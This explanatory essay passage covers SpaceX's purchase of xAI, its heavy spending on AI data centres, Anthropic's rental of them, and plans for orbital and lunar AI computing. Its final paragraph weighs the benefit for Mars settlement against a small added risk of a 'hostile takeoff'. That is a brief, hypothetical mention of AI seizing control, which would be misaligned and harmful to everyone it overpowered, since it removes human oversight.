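SpaceX, the company most committed to settling Mars, is now also a large AI company. In February 2026 it bought xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to FOX 5 New York. TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* reports that more than half of SpaceX's capital spending in 2025 went on AI infrastructure. Futurum's *SpaceX S-1* (2026) puts the share at 76 per cent, or $7.72 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, and adds that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres.

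SpaceX sees the two businesses as parts of one plan. In its *S-1* (2026), the filing required before it could sell shares to the public, the company says its reusable rockets could quickly put large numbers of satellites carrying AI computers into orbit. According to Clubic, Musk expects AI to need more energy than Earth can supply and wants to use a lunar base to power it with sunlight. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quotes a warning from the same filing that orbital computing and industry on the Moon are at an early stage and may never be profitable. If they do become profitable, the city that Musk presents as a way of securing civilisation will also be a place for training more powerful AI.

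It is hard to say how much this adds to the risk. xAI existed before SpaceX bought it, and Anthropic could probably have rented computers elsewhere, though perhaps later or at a higher price. Profits from AI might also pay for rockets and bring a settlement closer, but that would not justify much extra risk. If the money doubled the chance of having a settlement ready in time, from 2 to 4 per cent, an increase of about 0.01 percentage points in the risk of a hostile takeoff would cancel the gain.
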